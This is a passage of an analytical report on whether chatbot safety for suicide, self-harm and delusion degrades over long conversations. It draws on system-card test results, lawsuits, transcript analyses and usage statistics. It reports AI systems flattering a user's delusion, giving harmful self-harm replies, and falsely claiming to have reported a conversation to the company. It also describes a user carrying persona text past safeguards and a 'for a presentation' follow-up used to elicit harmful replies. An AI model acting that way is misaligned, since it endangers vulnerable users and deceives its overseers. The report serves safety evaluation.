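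The 95% figure is harder to interpret, because the post does not define a long conversation or state whether the percentage refers to replies or to whole conversations. On a separate, general mix of more than 1,000 difficult self-harm conversations, the October version scored 91%. The gap is more likely to reflect a difference in difficulty between the two sets than greater reliability in long conversations.

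OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (November 2025) describes the company's pre-release tests as "typically very long conversations seeded with undesired behavior from past models". The model under test receives a conversation in which an older chatbot has already behaved badly, and a grader assesses what the model writes next. This measures whether the model can recover from earlier bad replies. A low score could come from the length of the conversation, the bad replies in it, or both.

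These conversations were fixed, so a model's answer could not affect what the user wrote next. OpenAI changed this in March 2026. Its *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* reports "dynamic" tests, in which a simulated user responds to whatever the model writes and the grader checks every reply instead of only the last. The model can now make the first mistake itself and then have to continue from it, which is closer to how a chatbot's concessions might accumulate.

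The following table compares the self-harm scores of successive default ChatGPT models with their predecessors' scores from the same OpenAI card. The October 2025 figures come from *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), and the August 2026 figures come from *GPT-5.6* (2026), the card for an update to ChatGPT.

| Published | Test | Predecessor | New model |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Fixed, intent | GPT-5 (August version), 87.4% | GPT-5 (October version), 93.3% |
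| October 2025 | Fixed, instructions | GPT-5 (August version), 80.5% | GPT-5 (October version), 89.0% |
| March 2026 | Fixed | GPT-5.2 Instant, 92.3% | GPT-5.3 Instant, 89.5% |
| March 2026 | Dynamic | GPT-5.2 Instant, 92.0% | GPT-5.3 Instant, 91.1% |
| August 2026 | Fixed | GPT-5.5 Instant (June version), 93.7% | GPT-5.6 Sol, 93.4% |
| August 2026 | Dynamic | GPT-5.5 Instant (June version), 96.7% | GPT-5.6 Sol, 90.1% |

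The August 2026 results are the best argument for dynamic testing, because the fixed test alone would have missed a decline in safety. GPT-5.6 Sol was about as safe as the model it replaced on the fixed conversations, but in the dynamic ones the share of replies that broke the rules tripled, from 3.3% to 9.9%. OpenAI called the difference statistically significant.

OpenAI released the model anyway. It wrote that harmful replies about self-harm had not increased in trials with real users, and that it would keep monitoring such replies. But OpenAI had warned in the GPT-5.1 card that such trials produce very uncertain estimates, because few users take part and harmful replies are rare. On the other hand, the company ran the August tests without the filters and other safeguards used in ChatGPT, so some of the bad replies might never have reached a user.

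OpenAI cautions that scores from different cards, such as those in the table, are generally not comparable because its rules, graders and test conversations change over time. GPT-5.3 Instant scored 91.1% on the dynamic self-harm test in the March card and 81.6% in the August card. Even the measured gap between the same two models can change. In October, the newer version of GPT-5 scored 5.9 points higher than the older one on self-harm intent, but when OpenAI reported both versions again in November, each scored 89.3%. The gain on self-harm instructions was 8.5 points both times.

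### What an average leaves out

The dynamic score is the share of all the chatbot's messages that follow the rules, so it does not show whether failures were clustered in a few conversations or spread across all of them. It also cannot show whether failures came early or late in a conversation, which is what the claim is about.

OpenAI uses a stricter measure for deliberate attacks. In a multi-turn jailbreak test in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), an attacker gets a fixed number of attempts, and the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. Applying the same rule to the replies in a conversation with a distressed user would show how the chance of at least one failure grows as the conversation continues.

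Clinicians and researchers at King's College London and other institutions raise a broader objection in *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, a 2026 article in a mental health journal. They argue that tests usually score an end point, often after one or a few scripted turns, while the risk builds gradually. A chatbot might confirm a person's false belief a little more firmly each day. A grader who reads only the last message would not learn when this began, whether the chatbot ever challenged the belief, or whether it kept challenging it.

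They want researchers to grade the whole conversation and publish the results turn by turn, including when a chatbot intervenes and whether it keeps doing so. They also propose checking short tests against longer, more realistic conversations. Their criticism applies directly to OpenAI's fixed tests, which grade the final reply. OpenAI's dynamic tests partly address this by grading every reply, but the company loses much of the benefit by publishing only the average.

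Part of the objection applies to any test that uses only text. A person can lose sleep, withdraw from friends and become preoccupied with a chatbot even if it never writes anything a grader would mark as unsafe. Two people can also write similar messages in very different states of mind. The article therefore recommends studying people after their conversations, including their sleep and how certain they are of their beliefs, and linking transcripts donated with consent to health records. This would be far slower than testing a model before release and could not be used to check in advance whether a new model was safe, but it could show whether the quick tests predict harm.

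The grading standard is also open to doubt. Clinicians who rated replies for OpenAI's October update agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. A score of 91% means that a model followed OpenAI's written rules in that share of the test conversations, but experienced clinicians might not approve of its replies at the same rate.

### Anthropic's results

Anthropic reports how often its models respond "appropriately", which seems to require more than avoiding forbidden content. A reply that ignored a user's remark about hopelessness and answered their question about dinner might pass OpenAI's test but fail Anthropic's. In multi-turn scenarios about suicide and self-harm, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 86% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.5 78%, compared with 56% for the older Opus 4.1. Anthropic also tested whether its models could correct course in real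 conversations that had already become concerning, which is similar to OpenAI's test with seeded conversations.

Anthropic's scores are also hard to compare over time. According to *Section 8*, an outside reader's notes on the Claude Mythos Preview system card, that model scored 94% on multi-turn conversations about suicide and self-harm, while Opus 4.6 scored 64%. The notes link the improvement to updated graders, which check for referral to crisis services and for concerns about the role the AI takes on. A stricter standard might also explain why Opus 4.6 appears so much worse than its predecessor, Opus 4.5.

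In June 2026, Anthropic reported that its new models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, were worse in some respects than earlier models at responding to discussions of suicide and self-harm. It addressed this largely by changing the system prompt on its own website, claude.ai. This fix is quick, but it does not apply to people who use the model through another company's app. Its effect could also fade in a long conversation, as can happen with other opening instructions.

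In the card for Mythos 5.1, published in September 2026, Anthropic reported that the model responded badly to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models, but did about as well as Mythos 5 in multi-turn tests. This runs against the usual expectation. Reliability in short and long exchanges can evidently change separately, so a company that improves one cannot assume it has improved the other.

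### Safety summaries

In May 2026, OpenAI announced a repair for warning signs that are spread over time. It had retrained ChatGPT to connect signs within a conversation, and it had introduced "safety summaries" to carry them from one conversation to another. As OpenAI describes them, the summaries work in roughly this way:

1. A conversation contains signs of a serious risk, such as suicide or violence.
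2. A separate model, trained for safety reasoning, writes a short factual note about them.
3. The system stores the note for a limited time, apart from the general memory that ChatGPT uses to personalise its replies.
4. If the note is relevant to a serious safety concern in a later conversation, ChatGPT receives it as additional context.
5. ChatGPT, which OpenAI has trained to use such notes, can then calm the situation, withhold dangerous details or direct the person to help.

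A person might write on Monday about wanting to die and on Thursday, in a new conversation, ask how to find a new home for a dog. The question seems ordinary on its own, but with the note about Monday's conversation, ChatGPT has a reason to ask how the person is.

Unlike Microsoft's session cap, a summary can preserve the warning signs without the chatbot's earlier bad replies. This helps only if the person starts a new conversation, because the old one still contains those replies, including any concessions the chatbot made.

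The process is weakest at the start, because the system writes no summary if it misses the first signs, and mild signs are the easiest to miss. OpenAI's mental health experts helped decide when the system should create a summary and how long it should use one, but the company did not publish the criteria. A mistaken summary could also do harm by making ChatGPT treat innocent questions as suspicious. In more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries averaged 4.93 out of 5 for safety relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy, but these averages do not show how many summaries were seriously wrong. OpenAI also found that users had no meaningful preference between everyday replies written with and without summaries.

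### Improvement without a baseline

OpenAI reported that its May changes improved safe responses in long single conversations by 50% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 16% in cases of harm to others. Most of this gain presumably came from the retraining, since a single conversation already contains the warning signs. For risks spread over several conversations, safe responses on GPT-5.5 Instant improved by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 52% in cases of harm to others. OpenAI did not publish the scores before or after the changes.

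If the 50% is a relative gain, the new rate of safe responses is 1.5 times the old one. The same gain can then describe very different results:

| Safe responses before | Safe responses after | Unsafe responses before and after | Reduction in unsafe responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 30% | 80% to 70% | One eighth |
| 40% | 60% | 60% to 40% | One third |
| 60% | 90% | 40% to 10% | Three quarters |

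A model in the top row would still fail most of the time, while one in the bottom row would fail less than half as often as before.

The missing baseline cannot have been above about 67% (100 ÷ 1.5), because a 50% relative improvement on anything higher would exceed 100%. ChatGPT must therefore have failed in at least a third of these long self-harm tests before the update. If OpenAI meant 50 percentage points, the old score was 50% at most, and ChatGPT failed in at least half. Either way, more than six months after OpenAI reported over 95% reliability in long conversations, its model did far worse on another test of long conversations. Both figures can be accurate, because OpenAI designed the May test around risks that become clear only gradually, which the earlier figure did not cover.

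The October update includes scores, which show how much the choice of measure affects the apparent size of an improvement. On the set of more than 1,000 difficult self-harm conversations, GPT-5's share of safe replies rose from 77% to 91%. This is a gain of 14 percentage points, an 18% relative increase in safe replies, or a 61% reduction in unsafe ones. A reader who saw only the last figure would probably imagine the largest change.

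A percentage improvement can also hide a poor starting point. In August 2025, OpenAI announced that GPT-5 had reduced poor responses to mental health emergencies by 25%. In October, the company tested the August version on a new set of conversations with signs of delusions, psychosis or mania, and only 27% of its replies were acceptable. OpenAI had built the set from cases that its models handled badly, so the rate in ordinary use would be much higher. But readers could not have known from the August announcement that such a weakness remained.

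By September 2026, OpenAI was publishing tests closer to the problem of warning signs scattered across messages. It tested GPT-6 Astra on conversations about self-harm and violence in which typically no single message reveals the user's intent. OpenAI ran these tests with and without "safety context", a safeguard that combines signals from several conversations, and reported significant gains over earlier models on every set. Outside tests are still needed, because Peart and colleagues found that an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.5, rarely gave strong enough support when the signs were scattered.

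### Breaks, other models and other people

OpenAI's remaining repairs change the product around the model rather than the model's training. By August 2025, ChatGPT was suggesting a break during very long sessions. A break can reduce the number of replies, and so the chances of a bad one, but it doesn't change the conversation's length or direction if the person later returns to it. The reminder may help the person more than it improves the chatbot's replies. It is the only one of these repairs aimed directly at lost sleep and compulsive use, which can occur without a single unsafe reply. OpenAI announced the feature without reporting how many people stop when ChatGPT suggests a break.

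The October update describes a second approach: ChatGPT moves a sensitive conversation to a safer model. If that model fails less often at every reply, the switch lowers the risk from repeated chances, however long the conversation is. It helps with a bad trajectory only if the earlier replies, which presumably remain in the safer model's input, don't undermine its safeguards. Dispersion is the hardest case for this repair because the system first has to recognise that the conversation is sensitive.

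Other measures alert another person. Since autumn 2025, parents who have linked their account to a teenager's may receive a notification when OpenAI's systems and human reviewers detect signs of acute distress. For adults, OpenAI wrote in August 2025 that it was considering letting ChatGPT reach a chosen contact in severe cases. Eight months later, the company announced in *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) that a "trusted contact" feature was coming soon.

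Notifying a parent or friend does not change the chatbot's replies, so it addresses none of the four explanations for failures late in a conversation. It can still limit the harm, whichever explanation is right, if OpenAI's detection system detects the danger that the chatbot missed.

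## Records of real conversations that ended in harm

Scripted tests put nobody at risk, but they usually leave out a consumer product's filters, memory and hidden instructions. Transcripts of real conversations show how the whole product responds to a person whose mood, sleep and beliefs may change over weeks. However, nobody can rerun a real conversation with fewer messages to see whether it would have ended differently.

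### Adam Raine

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, began using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024, mostly for schoolwork. He died by suicide on 11 April 2025. According to his family's *First Amended Complaint*, his messages moved over several months from geometry and Spanish to loneliness, grief and finally suicide.

OpenAI wrote that the original complaint used "selective portions of his chats that require more context", and it gave the court the transcripts under seal. Outsiders must therefore rely on excerpts and counts that either side released. Fortune (2025) and Tech Policy Press reported the family's counts. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) describes the court filing that contains OpenAI's figure. Free Press Journal's *Here's What A Teen Spoke To ChatGPT* reports that The Washington Post made another count from account data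 that the family's lawyers supplied.

| What was counted | Number | Who gave the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Raine's mentions of suicide | 213 | The family |
| ChatGPT's mentions of suicide | 1,275 | The family |
| Messages that OpenAI's systems flagged for self-harm | 377 | The family |
| Flagged messages with a confidence score above 50% | 181 | The family |
| Flagged messages with a confidence score above 90% | 23 | The family |
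| ChatGPT's warnings against suicide | 74 | The Washington Post, from the family's data |
| Times ChatGPT directed Raine to seek help | More than 100 | OpenAI |

The family points out that ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, six times as often as Raine did. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because the count includes replies in which a safeguard worked, such as those that gave the number of a suicide hotline.

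OpenAI's figure is also less reassuring than it looks. If ChatGPT directed Raine to help 100 times, each time in answer to a different flagged message, about 277 of the 377 flagged messages would still have received no such reply. Some of them may not have needed one, since the system's confidence was 50% or lower for just over half of the 377. Much depends on the threshold a company chooses, since a filter that acted only above 90% confidence would have acted on 23 messages, and one that acted above 50% on 181.

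The family also says that Raine's messages with self-harm content rose from two or three a week in December to more than twenty a week by April, according to a summary of the lawsuit in Daily Citizen's *ChatGPT ‘Coached’ 16-Yr-Old Boy to Commit Suicide, Parents Allege*. The amended complaint describes a tenfold increase in such messages, while his use of ChatGPT grew from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April. Both numbers rose roughly tenfold, so the proportion of his messages that concerned self-harm may have changed little. These counts also don't measure how well ChatGPT responded. To show that the safeguards weakened, someone would have to work out what share of his flagged messages received a good reply each month.

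The excerpts give some evidence about whether the safeguards faded. In the family's account, ChatGPT's early replies to Raine were already poor. If the safeguards had faded, those replies should have been good, as in OpenAI's example of a chatbot that first recommends a hotline and fails only after many messages. In late autumn 2024, Raine wrote that he felt lonely and had no happiness. ChatGPT explained emotional numbness and offered to explore his feelings, but did not suggest a mental health professional. Around the same time, he told it that he found the possibility of suicide calming when he was anxious, and it assured him that many people felt that way. The family says ChatGPT first gave him harmful information about methods in January 2025, before most of the growth in his use.

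ChatGPT's replies to Raine got worse, and his family alleges that in his last week it offered to draft a suicide note. But Raine's own messages had become much more dangerous by then, so a chatbot that went along with whatever he wrote would have produced the same progression even if its safeguards had not weakened.

The safeguards also continued to work some of the time. According to an account in the Oman Observer, Raine saw messages encouraging him to contact a helpline "again and again", particularly when he asked for specific information. Fortune reports that the chatbot sometimes offered crisis resources but often omitted them. The public record suggests that safeguards both worked and failed over a period of months. They seem to have responded more reliably to explicit requests than to statements of despair.

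OpenAI's lawyers explain the failures differently, arguing that Raine repeatedly disguised his intentions to get past the warnings (The Decoder, *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide*). The company calls this misuse (Booth, 2025, *ChatGPT firm blames boy's suicide on 'misuse' of its technology*). A disguised request could explain why a safeguard failed on a particular day, whatever the length of the conversation, but it does not explain the poor replies of late 2024, when Raine described his feelings openly.

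Raine's family blames OpenAI's rules and the product's design. According to the amended complaint, ChatGPT originally had to refuse to discuss self-harm. In May 2024 OpenAI instead instructed it to let users "feel heard and understood" and never to leave the conversation. In February 2025 the company removed suicide and self-harm from its list of disallowed content. The February change came too late to explain the harmful replies that the family dates to January. The May 2024 change came before Raine's regular use began, so if it made the replies worse, it did so from his first message.

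The complaint also criticises ChatGPT's memory, which stored personal details and carried them between sessions. Memory makes it hard to say how long Raine's conversations were. The first reply in a new session could draw on details from months earlier, so counting the messages in each session would understate how much earlier information the chatbot could use.

### Allan Brooks

In the second case, the harm was a delusion, and an outside researcher obtained the whole transcript. Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old Canadian father with no history of mental illness, spent three weeks in May 2025 talking to ChatGPT about what he came to believe was a world-changing mathematical discovery. *Man vs. Machine* (Milton, 2026) dates the beginning to 6 May. Kashmir Hill and Dylan Freedman of the New York Times analysed the conversation in August 2025.

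Brooks repeatedly asked whether the discovery was real, once adding "You're not just hyping me up, right", and ChatGPT reassured him more than fifty times, according to a summary by Jutla, Onwuzulike and colleagues. Amanda Askell, who works on the behaviour of Anthropic's chatbot Claude, told the Times that it can be difficult for chatbots to recognise that a long conversation has become absurd and to correct course, as Longreads (2025) reported. Her explanation applies only to long conversations that have already gone wrong.

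Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, got the full transcript from Brooks and published an analysis in October 2025. The transcript was longer than all seven Harry Potter books combined, according to *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT's delusional spirals*. Adler ran it through classifiers (programs that label text automatically) that OpenAI had developed with the MIT Media Lab to study users' emotional wellbeing. In a sample of 200 messages, more than 85% of ChatGPT's showed "unwavering agreement" with Brooks and more than 90% affirmed that he was unique, according to All Global News' *ChatGPT Delusions*.

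These percentages limit how late ChatGPT's behaviour could have changed, though they don't show exactly when it did. At least 85% of the sampled replies showed unwavering agreement. If the sample was spread evenly over the three weeks, and all the balanced replies came at the start, the balanced period lasted at most about three days. A slow decline over the whole three weeks would have produced a much lower rate of unwavering agreement. Three days of heavy use can contain hundreds of messages, so this doesn't show that the conversation went wrong in its first few replies.

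The figures also lack a comparison. A chatbot that flatters everyone would score highly on both measures even in a conversation about gardening, where flattery would do far less damage. Running the same classifiers on ordinary conversations from the same month would show how much of the 85% was specific to Brooks.

Adler also found a failure in the product rather than in the model's judgement. According to Fortune (2025), ChatGPT repeatedly told Brooks that it had reported their conversation to OpenAI for reinforcing delusions and causing psychological distress. It had made no such report. Although the chatbot could describe the danger, nothing in the product acted on that description. OpenAI had helped make suitable classifiers public but had not committed to using them in ChatGPT.

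### Logs from 19 users

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examined 391,562 messages from 19 people who had suffered psychological harm. It is a separate project from *DelusionEval*. Many participants came from a support group, and one had died by suicide. Most of the chats whose model the researchers could identify were with GPT-4o. The researchers defined 28 kinds of behaviour, such as a chatbot claiming to be sentient, and used a language model to label every message.

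The researchers checked the messages about suicide by hand and confirmed 69 in which a user expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or referred the person to help in 56% of these cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in about 10%. Users expressed thoughts of violence towards others in 82 messages, and the chatbot discouraged violence in only 17% of those cases. As in Raine's conversations, the same product gave both good and bad responses.

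The 19 people had 4,761 conversations. The median length was 14 messages and the mean was about 82, so a minority of very long conversations must have contained most of the messages. Moore and colleagues found that romantic messages, and messages in which the chatbot claimed to be sentient, were much more common in longer conversations. They suggest that safeguards against such behaviour may degrade over many turns.

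Their main analysis allows the opposite interpretation, that bad replies make conversations longer. For each message, they estimated how many more messages the conversation would contain. After a message expressing romantic interest, from either the user or the chatbot, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. After a chatbot claimed to be sentient, it was more than 50% longer. A chatbot that declares its love may keep the user talking. The result is a correlation, though, and people who want a long romantic conversation may also steer the chatbot towards one. Even so, length isn't necessarily the cause when bad replies and long conversations occur together.

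Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, used logs from 19 users to ask how one delusional message affects later ones. A message counted as delusional if it endorsed an impossible or highly implausible idea as true. In their statistical model, each such message makes further ones more likely, and the effect fades with every turn. If β is the initial strength of the effect and λ its rate of fading, the effect remaining after *k* turns is

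β·e^(−λk)

The effect is measured in log-odds, where adding 0.69 doubles the odds. The last column below shows the result of applying the formula to the estimates.

| Influence | β | λ | Effect remaining after two turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 1.51 | 0.28 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.86 | 0.22 |
| User on their own later messages | 1.01 | 0.29 | 0.57 |
| Chatbot on its own later messages | 1.25 | 0.27 | 0.73 |

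A user's delusional message had a very strong effect on the chatbot, but the effect almost vanished within two turns. The chatbot's own delusional messages had a weaker initial effect on its later ones, but they still doubled the odds of another after two turns. Averaged over whole conversations, the chatbot's influence on itself was the strongest of the four. In laboratory experiments, Lu and colleagues found that the latest user message largely determines a model's position, while other experiments suggested that a chatbot's earlier mistakes continue to affect it. These findings can both be true if, as in these conversations, the user's influence is strong but brief and the chatbot's is weaker but lasting.

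In the formula, the effects of successive delusional replies add up, but older ones keep fading, so the total levels off. If the chatbot endorsed a delusion in every reply, the total would reach about 93% of its maximum after ten replies. It would then make little difference whether the conversation had 50 messages or 5,000. The total would depend mostly on the last ten or so replies, which is an effect of trajectory. But Mehta and colleagues did not include length as a separate factor, so they cannot exclude an additional effect of length.

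The researchers also cannot prove from their model that the chatbot's earlier replies caused the later ones. If a user keeps asking about a supposed discovery without endorsing it outright, the subject itself could produce one delusional reply after another, and the model's estimate of the chatbot's influence on itself would wrongly include them. The researchers acknowledge that unmeasured factors like this could affect the result. A controlled experiment would settle the question, but they considered it unethical to induce long delusional episodes in people.

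Some users in the logs also recreated the effect of memory manually. One asked the chatbot for a text that would preserve its personality despite the safeguards, then repeatedly pasted it into new conversations and refined it. A session cap like Microsoft's would not have protected this person, because each new session began with material from earlier ones.

### Why harmful cases tend to be long

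The Raine, Brooks and 19-user records all became public because something went wrong. Moore and colleagues also excluded logs that showed no evidence of delusions. Choosing cases this way can make long conversations look dangerous even if safeguards don't weaken with length. If 1% of users each exchanged 100 times as many messages as other users, and every reply carried the same small risk of harm, a researcher who collected only harmful replies would find that about half went to that 1%.

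The explanations would be easier to separate with a comparison group of people who had equally long and personal conversations with the same version of the chatbot and came to no harm. Length would be a more plausible cause if the chatbot also became less safe as those conversations went on. If it stayed safe, what the users and the chatbot wrote would more likely explain the difference.

The users' histories also differ. Hamilton Morrin of King's College London and colleagues reviewed news reports of 17 people with psychosis linked to chatbots and found that some had progressed from harmless practical use to a consuming fixation, according to Managed Healthcare Executive (2025). This progression could come from the chatbot, a developing illness, or each making the other worse. Researchers quoted in Columbia Magazine have no reason to think that chatbot use alone can cause psychosis, and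 suspect that the people in reported cases were already close to serious mental illness. OpenAI similarly states in its filing that Raine had suicidal thoughts for several years before he used ChatGPT. Even if an existing illness made a user vulnerable, it does not explain why the chatbot gave a harmful reply.

### An audit of 20,000 ordinary sessions

Researchers can avoid selecting for harm by drawing conversations at random. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) randomly sampled 20,000 sessions from September and December 2025 with Ash, a chatbot designed for mental health support. All the sessions came from users who had agreed to share data for research. Four of the six researchers work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash.

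A language model screened the sessions and flagged 800 for possible suicidal thoughts or self-injury. Ash's classifier, which displays a banner with crisis resources, had already flagged 456. Psychologists reviewed the other 344 and confirmed a risk in 80. In 77 of these, the chatbot itself had offered crisis resources. The three failures all involved self-injury without suicidal intent.

Stamatis and colleagues give a failure rate of 0.38% (3 of 800 sessions), but psychologists found no risk in 264 of those sessions. Excluding them raises the rate to about 0.56% (3 of 536), which is still low. Psychologists also read 600 randomly chosen sessions to check for cases the screening had missed. Six involved suicidal thoughts or self-injury, and the chatbot had offered crisis resources in all six. Six cases are too few for a firm estimate, because even a chatbot that failed 39% of the time would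 have about a 5% chance of getting all six right.

A greater limitation is that the audit counted a session as a failure only if neither the chatbot nor the banner offered crisis resources. Raine's conversations contained dozens of warnings and referrals alongside the harmful replies, so many of his sessions might have passed. The audit shows that Ash rarely fails to mention help, but not that the rest of its replies were safe. The rates also combine short and long sessions, so they cannot show whether Ash became less reliable as a session went on.

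One of the sessions shows that earlier conversation can protect a user. The user had explained a private code of shapes and colours for self-harm and suicidal thoughts, and later wrote only in that code. The classifier missed the later messages because they didn't mention suicide explicitly. The chatbot, which had access to the earlier explanation, interpreted them correctly and offered crisis resources.

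### Failures in the first few replies

If length were the main reason for harmful replies, such replies should be rare at the start of a conversation. In an August 2025 study, the RAND Corporation asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude single questions about suicide. The chatbots generally avoided answering the most dangerous questions but were inconsistent on less extreme ones that could still harm people, according to an Associated Press report carried by Fortune (2025).

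Before auditing Ash's real sessions, Stamatis and colleagues tested models with ten prompts about self-harm and suicide, written by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. They sent each prompt to every model 100 times, followed by a second message claiming the information was for a presentation. A language model judged whether each reply was potentially harmful.

| Model | Harmful first replies | Harmful second replies |
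|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 12% | 13% |
| GPT-5.1 | 44% | 54% |
| GPT-5.2 | 29% | 23% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 12.5% | 29.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8.2% | 10.5% |
| Kimi K2 | 12.7% | 58.1% |
| Ash | 0.4% | 10.0% |

None of these replies came after a long conversation. The second message more than quadrupled the rate for Kimi K2 but slightly reduced it for GPT-5.2. The researchers ran the models without the consumer apps' filters and instructions, which might have blocked some of the harmful replies. The prompts were also chosen to expose weaknesses, so the rates do not apply to ordinary use.

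The same models scored almost perfectly on another test, in which a simulated user tried over several messages to extract information about methods of suicide or self-harm. They therefore failed more often on some single messages than in a longer conversation designed to break their safeguards. The two tests used different standards, but developers have probably trained their models hardest against the most obvious dangers, and a slightly less obvious request can succeed on the first message.

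A scripted conversation run by Nepal and colleagues suggests that a chatbot can also take on the role of a confidant without months of shared history. Claude Opus 5 answered the user's first refusal of outside help with "Okay. I'm here, and I'm not going anywhere," and asked whether the user was safe. In their complaint, the Raine family quotes similar assurances that ChatGPT gave after months of use, and presents them as part of a relationship that drew their son away from them.

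Some failures appear later in a conversation. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) gave four general-purpose chatbots the same opening message from a simulated teenage girl with suicidal thoughts. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 recognised the risk in their first replies. In the selected examples, Gemini 3.1 Pro produced a warning sign at turn 11. Grok 4.3 produced one at turn 20, when it endorsed a harmful belief and gave two crisis lines in the same reply. Each example is a single run, so they cannot show how often such failures happen or whether conversation length caused them.

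## How common long conversations are

Microsoft and OpenAI both presented long conversations as the exception. Four measures bear on whether they were right:

- the share of conversations that are long
- the share of users who have long conversations
- the share of all chatbot use, in time or messages, that comes from long conversations or heavy users
- the share of harmful outcomes that occur in long conversations

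The first can be tiny while the other three are large.

### The length of a typical conversation

Microsoft reported that about 1% of Bing chat conversations had 50 or more messages. The figure covers the first days of a search product in February 2023, when many testers presumably just wanted an answer.

Later company publications are less specific about length. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) traces the product's growth from launch to July 2025, but its main results concern topics and users. Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) examines conversations with 50 or more user messages, but reports only that they "were not the norm".

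Outside researchers have measured conversation length in several kinds of chatbot use. *WildChat* (2024) covers ChatGPT conversations from people who got free access in return for sharing their logs. *ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) covers 142,808 conversations that users of five chatbots posted through public links. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) uses the histories that 300 regular ChatGPT users were paid to donate. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) covers a customer-service chatbot, and *PIPPA* (2023) covers Character.AI, where people talk to invented characters. In the table, an exchange is a user message and its reply.

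| Source | Average length | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| *WildChat* | Mean 2.5 exchanges | 3.7% had more than 10 exchanges |
| Yan and colleagues | Mean 4.6 exchanges | Median 2 exchanges |
| Karnam and colleagues | Mean 6.0 exchanges | Standard deviation 17.8 |
| *Screen Before You Serve* | Median 3 user messages | About 5% had 10 or more user messages |
| *PIPPA* | Median 10 turns, mean 40 | The longest had 11,491 turns |

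Fewer than 3.7% of WildChat conversations can have reached 50 messages (25 exchanges). *ThoughtTrace* (2026) found that nearly 60% contained fewer than 1,000 tokens, whereas the longest many-shot prompts ran to nearly 70,000. Among Australian ChatGPT users, conversations on sensitive subjects were only a little longer than others. Those about health or self-care averaged 3.1 turns, and those about relationships and personal reflection averaged roughly 3.0, according to *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026).

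But Karnam and colleagues found that nearly 95% of the users in WildChat's larger, later release had only one conversation. Conversations in that release averaged 1.7 exchanges. Those of the study's own participants, who needed at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity to qualify, were more than three times as long on average. The standard deviation of their conversation lengths was about three times the mean, which implies that a minority of conversations ran far beyond six exchanges. These participants are heavier users than most, so the typical ChatGPT user probably falls between the two groups.

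The counting method also affects the result. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, used English conversations from four of the five chatbots in ShareChat and counted only the answers to which the user replied. Their average was 6.9 per conversation, which excludes every conversation with a single question. An older study of shared ChatGPT conversations, *Early ChatGPT User Portrait through the Lens of Data* (2023), found some with more than 700 turns, apparently because the users had never opened a new chat. The researchers removed 8,412 outliers, nearly 10% of the collection, to make a graph of the lengths clearer. That is reasonable in a study of typical use, but it leaves out the long conversations that matter here.

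Tests with simulated users can also leave out long conversations. The customer-service researchers capped their simulated conversations at eight user messages, so none was as long as the longest 5% of the real ones.

Microsoft's description is fairly accurate for conversations on general-purpose chatbots, but much less accurate for those on companion products. On Character.AI, the median conversation had 10 turns, and a minority of very long ones raised the mean to 40.

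### From conversations to people

The more conversations a person has, the more likely it is that at least one will be long. If 1% of conversations were long and each were independent of the rest, the chance of having had a long one would be about 10% after 10 conversations and 63% after 100. Karnam and colleagues' participants averaged 461 conversations each, for which the chance would be 99%. The true share of users who have had a long conversation is certainly lower, because some people have them often and others hardly ever do. But even if only 1% of conversations are long, a company cannot infer that only 1% of its users are affected.

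The donated histories show the gap between the two measures. Karnam and colleagues had a language model label each exchange by whether the user treated ChatGPT as an assistant, an adviser or a companion. By mid-2025, companion exchanges made up only 9.1% of the average participant's use, but nearly 70% of participants had at least one in a given month, up from around 40% in May 2024.

Anthropic reported that 2.9% of conversations with Claude were "affective", meaning the user sought something like advice, counselling or companionship. It did not analyse individual users, so the 2.9% could come from a small group who talk to Claude this way every day or from a large group who do so occasionally.

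An OpenAI post in October 2025 gave estimates for both users and messages but did not convert them into numbers of people. Dawn's *Over a million people every week show 'suicidal intent' on ChatGPT* (2025) did, using that month's total of more than 800 million weekly users.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | People, at 800 million users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
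| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

OpenAI called the mental health conversations that raise safety concerns "extremely rare". As a share of messages they are. The share of users is three to seven times higher, partly because one worrying message is enough to count a person for the week. (For suicide the two columns also use different definitions. The user figure requires explicit signs of planning or intent, while the message figure includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts.)

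The numbers of people are rough. The groups overlap, so adding the rows would count some people twice. OpenAI also warned that because these signs are so uncommon, small differences in measurement can greatly change the estimates. If its system wrongly flagged 0.05% of all users, that would be 400,000 people, not far short of the estimate for psychosis or mania. But the figures are weekly, and different people will show these signs in different weeks, so the yearly number must be larger.

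Any of these people may have had only short conversations, and many would have been in distress even if they had not used ChatGPT. The estimates measure how many people may need safeguards, not how often safeguards fail. They do show that the person in OpenAI's August 2025 example, who tells ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts, is one of a very large group.

### Where the time goes

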